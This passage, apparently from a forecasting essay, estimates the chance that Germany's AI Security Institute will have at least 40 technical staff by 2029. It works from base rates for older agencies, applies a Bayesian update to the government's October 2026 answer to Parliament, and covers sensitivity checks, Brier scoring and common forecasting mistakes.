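
- A post counts if the institute employs the person, or if a host agency has permanently assigned the post to the institute. Staff on loan don't count.
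- A technical post is one whose holder mainly designs, runs or analyses tests, or does research for them.
- A test must examine dangerous capabilities or safeguards in one of the year's leading general-purpose models, or in a specialised model with similar risks, such as one that could help design a pathogen.
- The evidence must come from an annual report, an audit or the government's answer to a parliamentary question, published by 30 June 2030. Without such evidence, the answer is no.

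The third rule matters because the institute's scope is still unsettled. According to dpa-AFX, the Bundesnetzagentur will handle the "safety" half of the work, which covers unintended errors such as a medical AI missing a tumour on an X-ray. Testing medical software would be useful, but it would provide little evidence of whether the institute can assess a new model from OpenAI.

The figure of 40 posts is a judgement, because Germany has published no staffing plan. Pralle and colleagues describe German proposals of €60 million to at least €75 million a year as similar to the British institute's funding. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) proposes at least €100 million over the first two years, or €50 million a year. The British institute has just over 100 technical staff, so a German one on these budgets might plan for 70 to 100. The working threshold for the older agencies was half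 the planned posts, which here means 35 to 50. Forty would still be a demanding target for a young institute, since the American one had around a dozen staff when Araujo and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024.

The working threshold also requires two consecutive years. Applying that requirement to Germany would give the institute only until the end of 2028 to hire all its staff, so the question covers 2029 alone. A yes would show one good year, which is weaker evidence than passing the full threshold.

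A question about money would have been easier to write but harder to settle. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, an article from November 2026, describes how the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation tried to add up AI spending in the 2026 core budget. Budget lines with a clear link to AI came to about €800 million. After the researchers read the itemised explanations, just under €400 million remained, of which only about €125 million was clearly for AI. Two careful people could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of six. In the digital ministry's own section, only three of more than 80 budget lines mention AI in their description.

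### Base rates and weights

Each rate below is the estimated chance that an older agency that started weak was working within three and a half years. The rates are meant for a rich country and are informed by the nearest available figures, but both they and the weights are judgements.

| Agency type | Nearest available figure | Rate (judgement) | Weight (judgement) | Rate × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
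| Environmental ministries | None | 20% | 20% | 4.00% |
| Human rights institutions | 19% rose from a B to an A within four years; none of the 12 first graded from 2012 to 2019 did so within five | 15% | 15% | 2.25% |
| Data protection authorities | 1 of 3 issued a first fine within 43 months; 6 of 27 in the EU had enough staff | 30% | 45% | 13.50% |
| Competition agencies | 8 of 17 examples rose early; first raids and large fines often took 5 to 10 years | 35% | 20% | 7.00% |
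| Weighted average | | | 100% | 26.75% |

The 43 months run from Germany's decision in June 2026 to the end of 2029. Of the three authorities compared, only Kenya's data protection authority issued its first fine that quickly. A rate of one in three is probably too high, because the comparison leaves out authorities that have never fined anyone.

The competition figure includes five agencies that later declined, because the forecast is only about 2029, when a rising agency and one about to collapse could look the same. The 35% rate is well below 8 of 17 (47%) because the 17 examples are not a random sample and many agencies needed more than 43 months to do anything difficult.

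Data protection authorities get the largest weight because the question is mostly about hiring technical specialists, which they struggled with most. Human rights institutions lack leverage, as the institute does, and are the closest match in three rows of the table of features. They still get the smallest weight because they monitor their own government and their grades measure legal design better than staffing. Environmental ministries might deserve more than 20%, since the early ones were about as numerous as the AI institutes, but no figure supports their rate, so a larger weight would make the forecast depend more on a guess.

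### Updating on the government's October answer

On 27 October 2026, almost five months after the decision to found the institute, the government told Parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding. The Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) also reports that the government wants to build up the institute step by step.

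Bayes' rule turns this evidence into a new probability. It requires two estimates: how likely such an answer would be if the institute is going to succeed, and how likely it would be if the institute is going to fail. Slow planning is common in both cases, especially among agencies that start weak. Suppose that half of the eventual successes would have given this answer after five months, and three-quarters of the eventual failures. Both figures are judgements. The calculation is then:

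- success, and no plans in October: 26.75% × 50% = 13.4%
- failure, and no plans in October: 73.25% × 75% = 54.9%
- chance of success, given no plans: 13.4 ÷ (13.4 + 54.9) = 19.6%

The forecast chance of success falls modestly, from about 27% to about 20%, because the evidence is only one and a half times as likely if the institute fails as if it succeeds.

Two other discouraging facts should change the forecast little. The government also said that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model itself, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*. Henrich's *Auf der Suche nach einem "einfacheren" Regelwerk für KI* (2026) reported that the institute was still under construction in early November. An institute without a staffing plan was unlikely to be running tests or fully built, so these facts mostly repeat what the October answer already showed. The missing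 test of Mythos might also only mean that Anthropic had not offered access. A further update should wait for evidence that could still have gone either way after the October answer.

### How much the answer depends on the choices

Changing one judgement at a time shows which ones matter. The other inputs stay as before.

| Change | Before the October answer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 20% |
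| Equal weights for the four agency types | 25% | 18% |
| Human rights institutions 55%, the others 15% each | 21% | 15% |
| Competition agencies 55%, the others 15% each | 29% | 21% |
| All four rates 10 points lower | 17% | 12% |
| All four rates 10 points higher | 37% | 28% |
| A fifth class, security bodies, with a rate of 60% and a weight of 30% | 37% | 28% |
| 65% of successes would have had no plans, instead of 50% | 27% | 24% |

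The rates for the four agency types matter more to the forecast than the weights do. A weighted average can't fall below the lowest rate or rise above the highest, so no choice of weights could take the updated forecast below 11% or above 26%. The rates also have the least evidence behind them, so following a random sample of older agencies from their founding would improve the forecast more than any refinement of the weights.

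The row for security bodies shows how much the objection about diffusion changes the forecast. Someone who thinks that fear makes governments serious, and gives that almost a third of the weight, would forecast 28% instead of 20%. The 60% figure is invented, because nobody has assembled a list of technical security agencies that includes the failures.

The AI institutes themselves could also be used to check the forecast. Governments had announced eight of them by the end of May 2024. Only the British one, which started with a working team, has clearly shown that it could pass a test like Germany's. If those of the EU, Japan and Singapore could pass it too, the share would rise from one in eight to one half. That range includes 20%, but it is too wide to correct the forecast.

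A reasonable estimate is 20%, though anything from about 12% to 28% is defensible. In most of the remaining cases, the institute would still have some capacity. It might have 25 technical staff and two completed tests, or 60 engineers on loan from the BSI, but either would count as a no.

### An institute without its own staff

Malaysia's institute has no confirmed staff. If it has none, and no agency with a pool of security engineers can lend it any, the answer to the same question, with the same threshold of 40 technical posts, would be much lower, perhaps 5% (a judgement). Most of the reduction should come from using base rates for agencies that began with no staff in countries with less money to spend. Those base rates already reflect the lack of staff, so it should not lower the forecast again.

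A better threshold would also be whether the institute employs ten technical people by the end of 2028, because that would distinguish a slow start from a mere announcement. The forecast question would have to specify which body it covers, since the government also gave a company, AI Malaysia Berhad, a similar role. If the company hires ten testers and the institute hires none, Malaysia would have gained capacity but the institute would still have none.

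### What to check each year

Germany's budget and parliamentary answers should provide most of the evidence. These are the signs to look for, roughly in the order in which they could appear:

1. Posts for the institute in the federal budget. More money for the BSI is not enough, unless the government specifies how much of it is for the institute.
2. A decision on the legal form, and a law that allows salaries above the federal scales.
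3. A permanent director with a fixed term and control over hiring.
4. Filled technical posts on 31 December, with the number of specialists who left during the year.
5. Models tested, whether the institute saw them before release, and whether its own staff did the work.
6. At least one change that a developer or a ministry made because of a test, confirmed by somebody outside the institute.
7. The site for the institute's second phase. Berlin is only the seat of the first. The Saarland, which offered to cover the rent for a time, still hopes to win the next one. A move in 2028 could cost the institute some of its staff just before the count.

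Before looking at a sign, a forecaster should write down how each result would change the forecast. Suppose today's forecast is 20%, and there is a 40% chance that the government will have created permanent posts for the institute by the end of 2027. If it has, the forecast might rise to 41%, and if it hasn't, fall to 6%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, must equal today's forecast: 40% × 41% + 60% × 6% = 20%. If the average came to 30%, the forecaster would already expect the forecast to rise and should have started from a higher number. All the figures here are judgements except the sum.

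### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 (0.2²) if the answer is no and 0.64 (0.8²) if it is yes. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

One result can't show whether 20% was a good forecast. If the institute succeeds, the forecast may have been wrong, or this may have been the one case in five. One result also can't show whether the October update was worthwhile. If the true chance is 20%, the expected score is 0.160 for a forecast of 20% and about 0.165 for the earlier forecast of 27%. Even a dozen forecasts would be too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

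A forecaster can still learn something by asking the same question about every institute and recording new probabilities each December. The average score can then show whether the forecasts beat a simple method, such as giving every institute the same base rate. Because the score is averaged over the years, a forecaster who notices a change in 2027 does better than one who notices it in late 2029. However, the institutes' results will not be independent. A single American decision to withhold models could make most of them fail at once, so twelve institutes provide less evidence than twelve unrelated cases would.

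### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to credit the institute with money meant for something else, such as two sums of €250 million reported in late 2026. In October, mobiFlip ran a headline about €250 million for safe AI, but that was the upper limit of a contract for AI platform services. The other sum, reported in November in coverage of the draft budget, was for data infrastructure under the economy ministry.

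Changing the question halfway is harder to notice. If the institute has 28 technical staff in 2028, its supporters may argue that the threshold should be 25, because 25 good people are worth more than 40 average ones. They could be right, but the forecast used a threshold of 40. It is more honest to keep the original question unchanged and add a second one with the new threshold.

Forecasters can also mistake survival for success. Germany's institute will very probably still exist at the end of 2029, because closing it would embarrass the government that founded it and keeping it small costs little. Its survival is therefore easy to forecast, but would be almost no evidence that anyone there can test a model.
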